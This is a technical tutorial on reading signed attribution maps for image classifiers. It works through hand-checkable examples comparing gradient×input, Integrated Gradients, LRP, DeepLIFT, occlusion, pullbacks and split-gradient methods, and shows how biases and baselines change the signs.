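# Signed attribution maps for image classifiers: how to read them and whether they measure feature relevance

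## What a signed attribution map is and what "relevance" can mean

A signed attribution map assigns one number to each pixel of an image, for one output of an image classifier. A positive number counts as evidence for the class that output represents, a negative number as evidence against it, and a number near zero as neither. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual display, a heatmap in which red marks pixels that raise the class score and blue marks pixels that lower it.

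People compute such maps because modern classifiers often have millions of parameters, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision from them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where a map could show the doctor which part of the scan produced the prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that a radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis more if she learned that it came from tissue she had herself judged cancerous, and might dismiss the model if the highlighted tissue had nothing to do with cancer. Whether either reaction is reasonable depends on what the map's numbers measure.

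### Image, template and score

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, for example from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour picture has three values per pixel, and their three attributions are commonly added to give one per pixel.

The classifier uses this list to compute one score for each possible class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. A score is called a *logit* before it passes through the softmax, which turns the scores S₁, S₂, … into probabilities by the rule P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ). Attribution usually starts from the logit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take it as the function to explain whenever there are several classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave an early reason for using logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional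 Networks*, which is that the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

The simplest classifier is linear. For each class it has one weight per pixel and one constant, the bias, and the score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

The weights of one class form an array of the same shape as the image, so you can picture them as a *template* laid over it. Light raises the score where the template is positive and lowers it where the template is negative. The bias b is the score of a black image.

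Suppose an image has four pixels with values x = (1, 1, 0, 0.5), and a classifier scores it using a template w = (3, −1, 2, −2) and no bias. Multiplying pixel by pixel gives the signed attribution map (3, −1, 0, −1), whose entries add up to the score of 1. Each entry is its pixel's *contribution* to the score. Pixel 1 is evidence for the class because it raises the score, while pixels 2 and 4 are *counter-evidence* because they lower it. Pixel 3 contributes nothing because its value is 0, even though its weight is as large in magnitude as pixel 4's.

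Pixel 3 gets zero because, by convention, we count darkness as absence. Sundararajan and colleagues use an analogy with blame to argue that some such convention is needed. When we blame a cause for an outcome, we compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. In a classifier, a reference input x′, called the *baseline*, represents the absence of the cause, and they suggest a black image for object recognition. With a general baseline, the contribution of pixel i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Pixel 3 would get 2 × (0 − 1) = −2 with an all-white baseline, so a contribution is hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used.

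In a linear model, the contributions add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score, whatever the baseline. This property is called *completeness*. If the baseline is black and the model has no bias term, the baseline's score is zero, so the contributions add up to the image's score.

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls this definition canonical for linear models, and there is an argument that it is the only one available. The argument uses three requirements that Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) examine in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. Attributions must be complete, a feature that never affects the score must get zero, and if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions must be the sums of theirs. If a model's score is just wᵢxᵢ, every other pixel gets zero, so completeness assigns the whole difference wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) to pixel i. A linear classifier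 is a sum of such one-pixel models and a constant, so the third requirement then determines all its attributions. For a curved function, the same requirements leave a remainder, which accounts for much of the difficulty with deep networks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound this remainder, under a further continuity condition, by the size of the function's second derivatives.

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, applied the same arithmetic to real images. She trained a linear classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black, and held all the biases at zero. The classifier has ten templates, one per digit, which are the same for every image. Each image needs its own ten maps, because the same stroke can count for one digit and against another. Over each map she printed the score of its class, which with zero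 biases is exactly the sum of the numbers in the map.

For an image of a 3, nearly all the digit's pixels are positive in the map for class 3. For an image of a 6, most of the digit's pixels are negative in the map for class 1, presumably because much of a 6 lies to the side of the upright stroke that makes a 1. These two digits were hand-picked, so they illustrate how to read a map but don't show how often maps are this clear.

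With a black baseline, black pixels contribute nothing to any class, however large their weights, so the black background gets zero in all ten maps. This includes the empty middle of a 0, which a person might well mention when telling it from an 8.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Some people measure a pixel's importance by the template. Simonyan and colleagues introduced their maps with the linear model and wrote that the magnitude of the weights defines the importance of the pixels. By that measure, pixel 3 in the small example is twice as important as pixel 2. If the products are the measure instead, pixel 3 has no importance and pixel 2 has some.

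Ancona and colleagues give an example, with money in place of pixels, that shows why both readings survive. A linear model predicts the capital C that two investments x₁ and x₂ will have produced in ten years:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂.

Judging by the weights alone, a dollar put into the second investment brings almost ten times as much as a dollar put into the first. If somebody invests x₁ = 100,000 and x₂ = 1,000 dollars, the first investment contributes 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second 10,000, for a total of 115,000. (The printed text gives the second contribution as 1,000, which must be a slip, since it gives the total as 115,000.) The first investment therefore contributes more despite its smaller weight. The weights are the right numbers for deciding where to put the next dollar, and the products of weight and amount invested are the right numbers for explaining where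 the 115,000 came from.

The weight measures *sensitivity*, which is how fast the score changes as the pixel changes. Simonyan and colleagues describe their own maps this way, as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. This describes a weight accurately but is a poor guide to what produced the score of the image at hand. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* distinguishes maps of gradients alone, which show what would happen to the prediction if a pixel became brighter, from maps relative to a baseline, which divide up the difference between two predictions.

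Weights and contributions can also be told apart by their units. A weight is an amount of score per unit of brightness, and a contribution is an amount of score. If brightness is stored from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 and the classifier is rescaled to match, every weight shrinks by a factor of 255, but every contribution measured from a black baseline stays the same. The contributions for an image add up to its score, while the sum of the weights has no useful meaning for a particular image.

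The usual labels for this distinction, "local" and "global", have two opposite meanings. Ancona and colleagues call the weights a *local* attribution, because they describe small changes around the input, and the products a *global* attribution, because they describe a feature's effect against a baseline. Haufe and colleagues call an attribution global if it depends only on the model and local if it also depends on the input, so for a linear model the weights are global and the products are local. Both usages are reasonable, but a reader who applies one paper's definitions to the other will get its claims backwards. Calling the weights "sensitivity" and the products "contribution" avoids this confusion.

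According to Sundararajan and colleagues, practitioners regularly debug a linear model's predictions by looking at the products of its weights and the input values. The natural extension to deep networks, gradient × input, replaces each fixed weight with the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel and multiplies it by the pixel value.

Maps also differ in whether they keep the sign of the evidence. Grabska-Barwińska calls a map that does an *attribution map* and reserves *saliency map* for one with no negative values, which shows where the important regions are. Taking absolute values turns an attribution map into a saliency map, but it discards the signs, so the step can't be reversed. In the four-pixel example, the absolute values are 3, 1, 0 and 1. Their sum, 5, no longer corresponds to any score, and pixels 1 and 2 now differ only in degree, although one supports the class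 and the other opposes it. Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values in their maps, and Ancona and colleagues left those maps out of their comparison for this reason.

### Four senses of relevance

Terminology varies across the literature. Ancona and colleagues note that other authors call an attribution value a "relevance" or a "contribution", and Molnar's chapter lists seven names for the same family of methods, including "sensitivity map", "feature relevance" and "feature contribution". Molnar also acknowledges that there is no ground truth against which to check an explanation. Haufe and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the fact that people often develop an algorithm without first stating the problem it should solve, so the algorithm ends up defining what importance is. Sarpong and Commey reach a similar view from the mathematical side. They write that when two methods disagree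 about a prediction, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method makes its own assumptions about what it means for a feature to be present or absent.

It helps to ask what a pixel's "relevance" means before asking whether a map measures it correctly. The word is used in at least four senses: contribution, removal effect, informativeness and logical relevance.

Contribution is the share of the score (or of its difference from the baseline's score) assigned to a pixel. In a linear model, there is one reasonable way to divide this total among the pixels.

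A pixel's *removal effect* is the classifier's original score minus its score when it is run again with that pixel replaced by its baseline value. Ancona and colleagues include this method in their comparison as Occlusion-1, with zero as the baseline. The removal effects for the four-pixel image are as follows.

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Contribution | Score after setting the pixel to 0 | Removal effect |
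|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The columns for contribution and removal effect agree, as they always do in a linear model with a zero baseline. Setting pixel i to zero deletes the term wᵢxᵢ from the sum, so the score falls by wᵢxᵢ. The removal effect of a group is likewise the sum of its pixels' contributions. For example, removing pixels 2 and 4 together takes the score from 1 to 3, a removal effect of −2, which equals their combined contribution. With another baseline x′, both quantities become wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so they still agree as long as both are measured against the same baseline.

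This depends on linearity. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare can match the effects of removing feature groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In a deep network, the effect of removing one pixel can depend on which others are still there, so contribution and removal effect are different quantities, and computing one does not by itself show anything about the other.

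Even a correct removal effect describes only how the classifier's score changes when the input changes. Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing attributions with causal effects, which most methods could estimate only under rarely stated assumptions about how the data arose. For example, blacking out a shadow on a scan may lower the score for a disease without changing the patient's condition.

*Informativeness* is a statistical association between a pixel and the true class in the data. It can be measured without a model, before any classifier is trained. It is probably what most people have in mind when they hear that a feature is important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reports the view that people who are given such an explanation often implicitly assume that the feature and the class are associated in reality. Haufe and colleagues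 turn this assumption into a test for methods, the statistical association property, which requires that any feature given nonzero importance be statistically dependent on the class.

The four-pixel example gives the weights and values, but not how often pixel 1 was bright in images of the class compared with images of other classes. A pixel can contribute to the score without being informative about the class, or be informative without contributing. As an example of the second case, two neighbouring pixels that always have the same brightness are equally informative, but a classifier can put all its weight on one and none on the other, which then contributes zero to every score.

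For the opposite case, consider a corner pixel that is black in every training image and so cannot be associated with any class. Because its value is always zero, ordinary gradient training without a penalty on large weights never moves its weight from its random starting value. A speck of dust in that corner of a new image will then receive a positive or negative contribution from that random weight. Suppressors are a more serious version of this case. They are features that have no association with the class but get large weights because they help cancel noise in other features.

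*Logical relevance* comes from work that applies formal logic to classifiers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, start from sets of features that guarantee the prediction. If the features in such a set keep their present values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if no smaller set inside it also guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set and irrelevant otherwise. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes irrelevance as a fairly demanding condition.

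The four-pixel image shows how much this can differ from contribution. Let each pixel take any value from 0 to 1, and let the classifier report the class whenever the score exceeds 0.5. Fixing pixel 1 alone is not enough, because the worst case for the others (pixels 2 and 4 fully bright, pixel 3 black) lowers the score to 0. Fixing pixels 1 and 4 is enough, because the worst case is then 3 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 1. Every set that gives the guarantee includes both of these pixels, so the pair is the only minimal set.

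Pixels 2 and 4 have the same contribution, −1, and the same removal effect, but only pixel 4 is logically relevant. Pixel 2 is already at maximum brightness, so it can't lower the score any further. Pixel 4 is only half bright, and the prediction depends on it not getting much brighter. Determining logical relevance requires considering every image the classifier could receive, which is feasible with four pixels and a linear score but much harder with a photograph and a deep network.

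## Computing the map for a deep network

A linear classifier stores a template for each class, so computing its map takes one multiplication per pixel. A deep network has no stored templates, but for the most common kind of network you can work out the template that applies to a particular image and then multiply as before. The bias terms are harder to carry over, and they can change the signs in the map.

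### A template for each image

A deep network passes the image through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a bias to each sum, and applies a nonlinear function, called the activation, to each result. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

For one given image, each ReLU multiplies its input either by 1 or by 0. You could write down these ones and zeros, put them in place of the ReLUs, and get exactly the same scores. Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring values, likewise reduces to picking one fixed position. Only multiplications by constants and additions are left, and these collapse into one linear formula:

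f(x) = A[x]·x + b[x].

A[x] has one row per class, which is the template for that class, and b[x] has one number per class. The square brackets show that both depend on the image, because different images can switch on different ReLUs.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) develop the general theory behind this formula in *Mad Max*. They prove that a large class of networks, including convolutional and residual ones, are spline operators. A network with ReLU and max-pooling therefore divides the space of possible images into regions and applies a single linear formula, template plus bias, within each. They describe the network as building templates that depend on the input and comparing the image with each of them. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, this account is only approximate.

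*Semi-Supervised Learning via New Deep Network Inversion* (Balestriero, Roger and colleagues, 2017) gives both terms of the formula layer by layer. The template A[x] is the product of all the weight matrices and switches, from the last layer back to the first. The term b[x] is the sum of the layers' biases, each carried forward through the later layers. Because A[x] is the derivative of f with respect to the image, one backward pass gives the template for a class without multiplying out the matrices. The same procedure computes gradients during training.

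Gradient × input is therefore an input-times-template product, as in the linear case. It divides A[x]·x exactly among the pixels and leaves out b[x].

A deep network's template comes partly from the image itself, whereas a linear template is the same for every image, so its positive weights reflect something general about the class. Balestriero and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every image has length 1 and the squared lengths of the C class templates add up to at most K. The best template for the correct class is then the image times √((C−1)K/C), and the best template for every other class is the image times −√(K/(C(C−1))). With ten classes and K = 1, these factors are about 0.95 and −0.11.

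Multiplying such a template by the image gives pixel i a contribution of 0.95·xᵢ² for the correct class and −0.11·xᵢ² for any other. The correct class's map would contain no negative values and would be a squared copy of the picture. Real networks can't reach this optimum freely because one set of weights has to produce the templates for all images. Still, this result is a reason not to be too impressed when a map resembles the object. Similarly, gradient × input was first proposed as a way to sharpen maps, but Ancona and colleagues note that it remains unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image.

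### Five ways to choose the slope

The methods that Ancona and colleagues compare all multiply each input by some kind of slope. S is the logit of the chosen class, and Rᵢ is the map's value for input i.

*Gradient × input* uses the slope at the image itself:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

It takes one forward pass, one backward pass from S, and one multiplication per input.

*Integrated Gradients* uses the average slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the image:

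Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In practice, you choose a baseline x′ (often zero), compute the gradient at several points along the line from x′ to x, average the gradients and multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The values add up to S(x) − S(x′), so the map is complete.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. The chosen output unit begins with a relevance equal to its score, and the other outputs begin with zero. If unit i has activation xᵢ and sends zⱼᵢ = wⱼᵢxᵢ to unit j in the next layer, the ε version of the method, ε-LRP, gives it

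rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ · zⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)), where zⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ + bⱼ.

Each unit thus divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The small number ε prevents division by a value close to zero.

*DeepLIFT*, in the version with the so-called Rescale rule, does the same with differences from a baseline. It needs an extra forward pass, with the baseline as input, to record the reference values z′ⱼᵢ. The output unit starts with S(x) − S(x′), and the backward rule is

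rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ · (zⱼᵢ − z′ⱼᵢ) / Σₖ(zⱼₖ − z′ⱼₖ).

*Single-feature occlusion*, or Occlusion-1, gives each input its removal effect, with zero as the baseline:

Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0).

The occlusion score also equals xᵢ times an average slope, taken as xᵢ alone goes from zero to its value and the other inputs stay fixed. The drawback of occlusion is the number of extra forward passes. An MNIST digit needs 784, and a 224 by 224 photograph needs 50,176 if you black out whole pixels.

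Ancona and colleagues prove that the recursive rules for LRP and DeepLIFT both amount to an ordinary backward pass with a different slope at each activation. If f now stands for the activation function, the slope is f′(z) for the true gradient, f(z)/z for ε-LRP, and (f(z) − f(z′))/(z − z′) for DeepLIFT. Software that computes gradients can therefore compute these maps once you override the slope of the activations.

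For a ReLU, the slope f(z)/z used by ε-LRP is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as the derivative used by gradient × input. The two methods are therefore equal in any network whose only activations are ReLUs, if ε is negligible. ε-LRP also equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its activations satisfy f(0) = 0, because every reference value inside the network is then zero.

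Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives the same map as these methods in a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the whole image by a positive factor doesn't change which ReLUs are active, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the image, and its average equals the gradient at the image. Occlusion can still give a different map, because removing a single input can change which ReLUs are active. All five methods give the same map if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task.

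With other activations, ε-LRP can give badly wrong results. A sigmoid has f(0) = 0.5, so at z = 0.01 the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, although the true slope is about 0.25. At z = −0.01 the ratio is about −50, although the slope is still positive. A tiny change in z can therefore reverse the sign of everything that passes back through the unit. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful maps with sigmoid and softplus activations.

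DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give identical results for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, because each hidden unit's weighted sum changes linearly as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline. In deeper networks the results can differ, because DeepLIFT averages each unit's slope before multiplying slopes across layers, while Integrated Gradients multiplies first and then averages. Ancona and colleagues still found a very high correlation between the two methods in most settings.

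The exception is a network that multiplies features together, as the gates in some recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT loses completeness on the function h = ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂). At (3, 2), h is 4. With a zero baseline, their formulas give DeepLIFT attributions of 4 for each input, which add up to 8, and Integrated Gradients attributions of 8/3 for x₁ and 4/3 for x₂, which add up to 4.

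### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one score:

f = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

At (3, 1), the first ReLU outputs 2 and the second outputs 3, so f = 4 − 3 = 1. Both ReLUs are on. Removing them gives 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1), or

f = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.

The template for this input is (1, −3), and b[x] is +1. Gradient × input gives (3, −3), which adds up to 0, so the whole score of 1 comes from the bias.

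ε-LRP reaches the same numbers by another route. The ReLU that outputs 2 has weight 2, so it receives a relevance of 4. Its inputs sent it 3 and −1, and they get 6 and −2. The other ReLU receives −3. It had 3 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from its bias, so these get −3, −1 and +1. The totals are again 3 and −3, with +1 left in the bias.

With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both give (3.75, −2.75), which adds up to 1. The weighted sum at the ReLU with the bias rises from −1 at the baseline to 3 at the image. The ReLU is off for the first quarter of the way, so its average slope is ¾. As a result, both methods assign the bias's +1 to the inputs, three quarters of it to x₁ and one quarter to x₂.

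Some versions of LRP do this too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) leaves the bias out of the rule's denominator, which also gives (3.75, −2.75) here. Two programs described as computing LRP can therefore produce different maps of the same network.

For occlusion, setting x₁ to zero gives a score of 0 and setting x₂ to zero gives a score of 4, so the removal effects are 1 and −3.

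| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| ε-LRP, bias in the denominator | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT from zero | 3.75 | −2.75 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 3.75 | −2.75 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | −3 | −2 |

The three methods give the same signs but rank the features differently by size. x₁ ties with x₂ in gradient × input, ranks first in Integrated Gradients, and is a distant second in occlusion.

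At other inputs even the signs disagree. At (1.2, 1) the score is −0.8 and the template is still (1, −3). Gradient × input gives x₁ a value of +1.2, and Integrated Gradients from zero gives it about +1.75. But setting x₁ to zero raises the score from −0.8 to 0, so its removal effect is −0.8. If you hold x₂ at 1 and raise x₁ from 0, the score falls until x₁ reaches 1 and then rises. The gradient at 1.2 reflects only the final rise, while the removal effect also includes the larger fall before it. Integrated Gradients follows a different path, on which x₂ grows along with x₁.

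All of these numbers are correct. In the linear case, a feature counted either for or against the class, but here x₁ supports the class by one definition and opposes it by another. The sign of a deep network's map therefore means little unless you know which slope was used to compute it.

### What biases do to the signs

The +1 left over in the example has a place in a complete account of the score. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed such an account in 2019 under the name of the full-gradient decomposition. As Grabska-Barwińska presents it, every bias gets an attribution of its own, which is its value times the derivative of the score with respect to it:

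S = Σᵢ xᵢ·∂S/∂xᵢ + Σₙ bₙ·∂S/∂bₙ.

In the example, the bias is −1 and the derivative is −1, so their product is the missing +1.

In a convolutional network, the same bias acts at every position of a layer, so its attributions also form a map, usually coarser than the image. The FullGrad method of Srinivas and Fleuret combines these maps with the input map. It first takes absolute values, rescales them and enlarges the maps to the size of the image, so the final picture loses the signs and exactness of the original decomposition.

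Grabska-Barwińska extends the decomposition to hidden layers. For any layer, she multiplies the activations by their gradients and sums over the channels at each position. The values in this map, plus the attributions of all biases in later layers, add up to the class score. A network has one such signed map per layer, and the maps can have very different totals if the biases are large.

She tried this on ResNet-50, a widely used residual network, with a photograph of a gazelle. The network's score for "gazelle" was 18.3, but the totals of its layer maps were far from 18.3, and many were negative. Large regions of the maps changed sign between layers.

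Her proposed explanation is that biases allow a network to carry a quantity upside down. A chain of one ReLU and one output can copy its input x by computing

y = w⁻¹·ReLU(wx + b) − b/w,

as long as b is large enough to keep the ReLU on. (The printed formula has a plus sign before b/w, which must be a slip.) With w = −1 and b = 10, an input of 3 becomes 7 in the hidden unit, and the output is −7 + 10 = 3. The hidden unit's attribution is its activation times its gradient, or −7, while the attribution of the input is +3. The copy is perfect, yet the same evidence is blue at one layer and red at the next. Without a bias, a negative w would simply turn the ReLU off for any positive x, so the network has to use a positive w, and the sign stays the same.

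To test how much the biases matter, she gradually reduced them to zero in ResNet-50 and in VGG-16, an older network, and retrained each network to match its original outputs. VGG-16 fully recovered its performance, and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of it. In the retrained ResNet-50, each layer's map for the gazelle added up to the score of 20.2 and matched the animal's position better than before.

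In her quantitative comparison, the signed maps of ResNet-50 became more accurate without biases, but the unsigned maps hardly improved, and the best visual explanations she could extract from the network did not get better. She concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. That is fair if a map only has to show where the important regions are, because swapping signs doesn't change the absolute values. For someone who wants to read evidence for and against a class, the improvement in the signed maps is more relevant.

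How much the biases matter depends on the network. Grabska-Barwińska also set them to zero, without retraining, in more than 20 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the modern ones stopped working. The networks that still worked were those without batch normalization, a type of layer that recentres and rescales the values passing through it and so adds its own shifts. Only one of these networks, which included VGG-16 and AlexNet, lost more than 1% of its accuracy. Removing the biases also had little effect on the maps for VGG-16.

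### Replacing the raw gradient

One response to these difficulties is to build a network whose score is exactly W(x)·x, with no bias left over. Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks, or CoDA-Nets, do this by computing the weights of each unit from that unit's own input. B-cos networks use fixed weights but rescale the result. If w is a weight vector of length 1, a B-cos unit outputs

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (w·x),

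where cos(x, w) measures how closely the input points in the direction of the weights. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. With a larger B, the unit responds strongly only to inputs that line up with its weights, so training has a reason to make them line up.

The template in such a network is generally not the gradient, because the weights or scale factors also change with the input. Computing the template with a backward pass requires holding those factors fixed. A negative value is then the amount that input subtracts from the score, as in a linear model with a black baseline, and no bias elsewhere can offset it. However, a template that lines up with the image has the same sign as the image at most positions, so the design favours positive contributions for the predicted class, much as in the theorem about optimal templates. The method also requires a network of this type. The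 closest option for existing models is B-cosification, which changes a pretrained network's architecture and trains it further.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, 2025) leave the network unchanged and modify only the backward pass. Their *pullback* is the template you get by freezing the input-dependent parts of the network, such as switches, attention weights and normalization statistics, and multiplying the layers together. Multiplying this template by the image gives the score without the contribution of the biases.

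For ReLU and max-pooling, the pullback is the gradient. The two differ for activations such as SiLU, which computes z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid. The pullback treats σ(z) as a fixed gate and multiplies by it, while the gradient also includes the change in the gate. At z = −2 the gate is about 0.12 but the derivative is about −0.09, so the two backward signals have opposite signs. The gate is also f(z)/z, the slope that ε-LRP uses, so for activations of this kind the pullback is essentially the older ε-LRP rule.

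To get something new from ReLU networks, Satkiewicz and colleagues soften the switches in the backward pass. Each ReLU multiplies the signal by Φ(z/τ) instead of by 1 or 0, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ = 0.6 in their experiments. Max-pooling similarly shares the signal among inputs at or near the maximum. The softening is meant to approximate the average template over slightly different inputs.

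In the two-input network, as x₁ moves from 0.9 to 1.2 with x₂ at 1, a ReLU switches on and the gradient for x₁ jumps from −1 to +1. The softened value rises only from −0.07 to 0.28. A negative value in a soft pullback therefore means roughly that brightening the pixel would lower the score on average over nearby images. It no longer describes a term in the computation for this image, and the products of the values with the input no longer sum to an exact quantity. The method keeps the signs but does not model the contributions of biases.

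Pullbacks were tested as a replacement for gradients in four procedures, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks (ResNet-50, VGG-11 and a transformer called PVT). Of 60 comparisons, 46 favoured pullbacks, seven favoured gradients and seven were inconclusive. The clearest gains were in infidelity, which measures the error in a map's predictions of how the score changes when the image is perturbed. On ResNet-50, infidelity fell from 83.3 for the plain gradient to 6.0 for the soft pullback. Pullbacks did less well on the transformer, where 13 of 20 comparisons favoured them and five favoured gradients.

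One of these procedures, PullbackAscent, moves the image a short way along the pullback, typically five times, and reports the total change as the map. A negative value therefore means that darkening the pixel would make the image more like the class, not that the pixel is currently evidence against the class. The procedure can bring out ostrich-like necks and beaks in photographs that contain no ostrich, so the map is useful for learning what the network responds to but is a poor record of what is in the photograph. PullbackAscent had the lowest infidelity of all the methods tested.

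Zimmermann and Loho take a different approach and separate the evidence for and against a class inside the network. They start from the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

and use it to rewrite a trained ReLU network as f = g − h. All the weights in g and h are zero or positive, so neither function can fall when an input rises. In the two-input network, for non-negative inputs, this gives

g = 2·max(x₁, x₂) + 1 and h = max(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 2x₂.

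At (3, 1), g is 7 and h is 6, so the score is 7 − 6 = 1. The gradient of g is (2, 0) and that of h is (1, 3), and subtracting the second from the first gives the original gradient, (1, −3). The split also shows that the weight of 1 for x₁ combines 2 in favour and 1 against, which the original gradient hides, while the weight of −3 for x₂ is entirely against.

That detail depends on the split, however. Adding the same rising function to both g and h changes no predictions, and it makes every feature seem to have more evidence on both sides. Zimmermann and Loho list finding an optimal decomposition as an open question in their conference slides. The difference between the two gradients is a property of the classifier, but until there is an agreed choice of decomposition, the size of each gradient is partly a convention.

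The gradients of g and h also become very large in a deep network because, without negative weights, no terms cancel. Subtracting a multiple α of their sum from each gradient addresses this numerical problem. Setting α = 0 leaves the separate gradients unchanged, while α = 0.5 gives a multiple of the original gradient. The best results mostly come from values in between. SplitGrad, a map made from these gradients at a late layer of VGG-16, had its strongest point on the object in 95.6% of test images at α = 0.35, compared with 89.8% at α = 0.5. At α = 0, the figure was 40.1%, lower than the 45.8% for a random map.

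The shift moves the boundary between positive and negative. Applying it once to the gradient of g gives a negative value when g's share of the sum of the two gradients is below α. Suppose a feature has gradients of 4 in g and 6 in h. The original gradient is 4 − 6 = −2, but with α = 0.35 the shifted value is 4 − 0.35 × 10 = +0.5. So a feature that lowers the score can have a positive value, and a negative value means that g's share is unusually small.

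SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, can subtract one relevance map from another, on the intuition that one holds the evidence for the prediction and the other the evidence against it. Before the subtraction, the two maps add up to the output of g, which would be 7 in the example, so their difference has signs but does not divide up the score. On several measures, the best SplitGrad and SplitCAM settings used absolute values. One of these produced the SplitCAM map that most often placed its strongest point on the object in VGG-16, at 93.8%. These results support using the method to locate objects, but they provide little evidence about whether its negative regions count against the prediction.

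In a small proof of concept on simple MNIST digits, Zimmermann and Loho trained networks from the start as a difference g − h and gave h the inverted image, with black and white swapped. The gradients of g highlighted strokes that were present, and those of h highlighted strokes that were missing. Negative values in this setup can represent absent features, which a map with a black baseline cannot show.

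### Which map to compute

For an existing ReLU network, gradient × input is the natural first choice. It needs only one backward pass, and each of its values is a term in the network's computation for that image. The map's total should be reported with the score, because the gap between them is b[x]. If the gap is large compared with the score, the positive and negative parts of the map may not balance the way they do in the classifier's sum. A small gap is only partly reassuring, since large biases can cancel each other.

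Integrated Gradients is worth its extra passes when the values must add up to the whole score difference, for instance when you want to report what share of it came from one region. However, the signs then depend on a baseline and a path. DeepLIFT approximates Integrated Gradients with less computation, but the approximation may be poor for networks that multiply features together. In a ReLU network without biases, both methods give the same values as gradient × input if the baseline is zero.

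Occlusion directly measures whether the presence of a pixel or patch lowers the score. At (1.2, 1) in the small network, it was the only method that gave x₁ the right sign for a claim of this kind. However, it is slow, and the result for a patch can't be predicted from the results for its pixels. A sensible compromise is to compute a gradient-based map first and then black out the few regions whose sign matters to the argument.

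Soft pullbacks suit a user who finds the raw gradient too erratic and wants to know which changes would make the image look more like the class to the network. Split gradients have been good at locating objects, but so far there is less reason to trust their signs. For someone who can still choose the network, the simplest option is to train one without biases or with B-cos units, so that the signed contributions add up exactly to the score.

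## Choosing the reference point and the output that fix the signs

A positive value means a pixel raises a chosen output compared with a chosen baseline. Changing either choice can reverse the sign, even if the classifier's predictions don't change.

### The same image with dark as 1

The four-pixel image from before has values (1, 1, 0, 0.5), and the template (3, −1, 2, −2) with no bias gives it a score of 1. A colleague might store her pictures the other way round, with 0 for white and 1 for black, so that the same image is (0, 0, 1, 0.5) in her files. To compute the same function, her classifier needs the template (−3, 1, −2, 2) and a bias of 2. Its score is 0 + 0 − 2 + 1 + 2 = 1. The two classifiers give the same score for every possible image, but their maps differ.

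| Pixel | Weight × value, 0 = black | Weight × value, 0 = white |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Bias | 0 | 2 |
| Score | 1 | 1 |

Both maps are calculated correctly. Multiplying a weight by a pixel's value measures the pixel relative to whatever shade the file format stores as 0, which is white in the colleague's files. Using a white baseline with the original files would produce her map. Pixel 4 is half bright, and brightening it lowers the class score. Its actual brightness therefore lowers the score compared with black and raises it compared with white.

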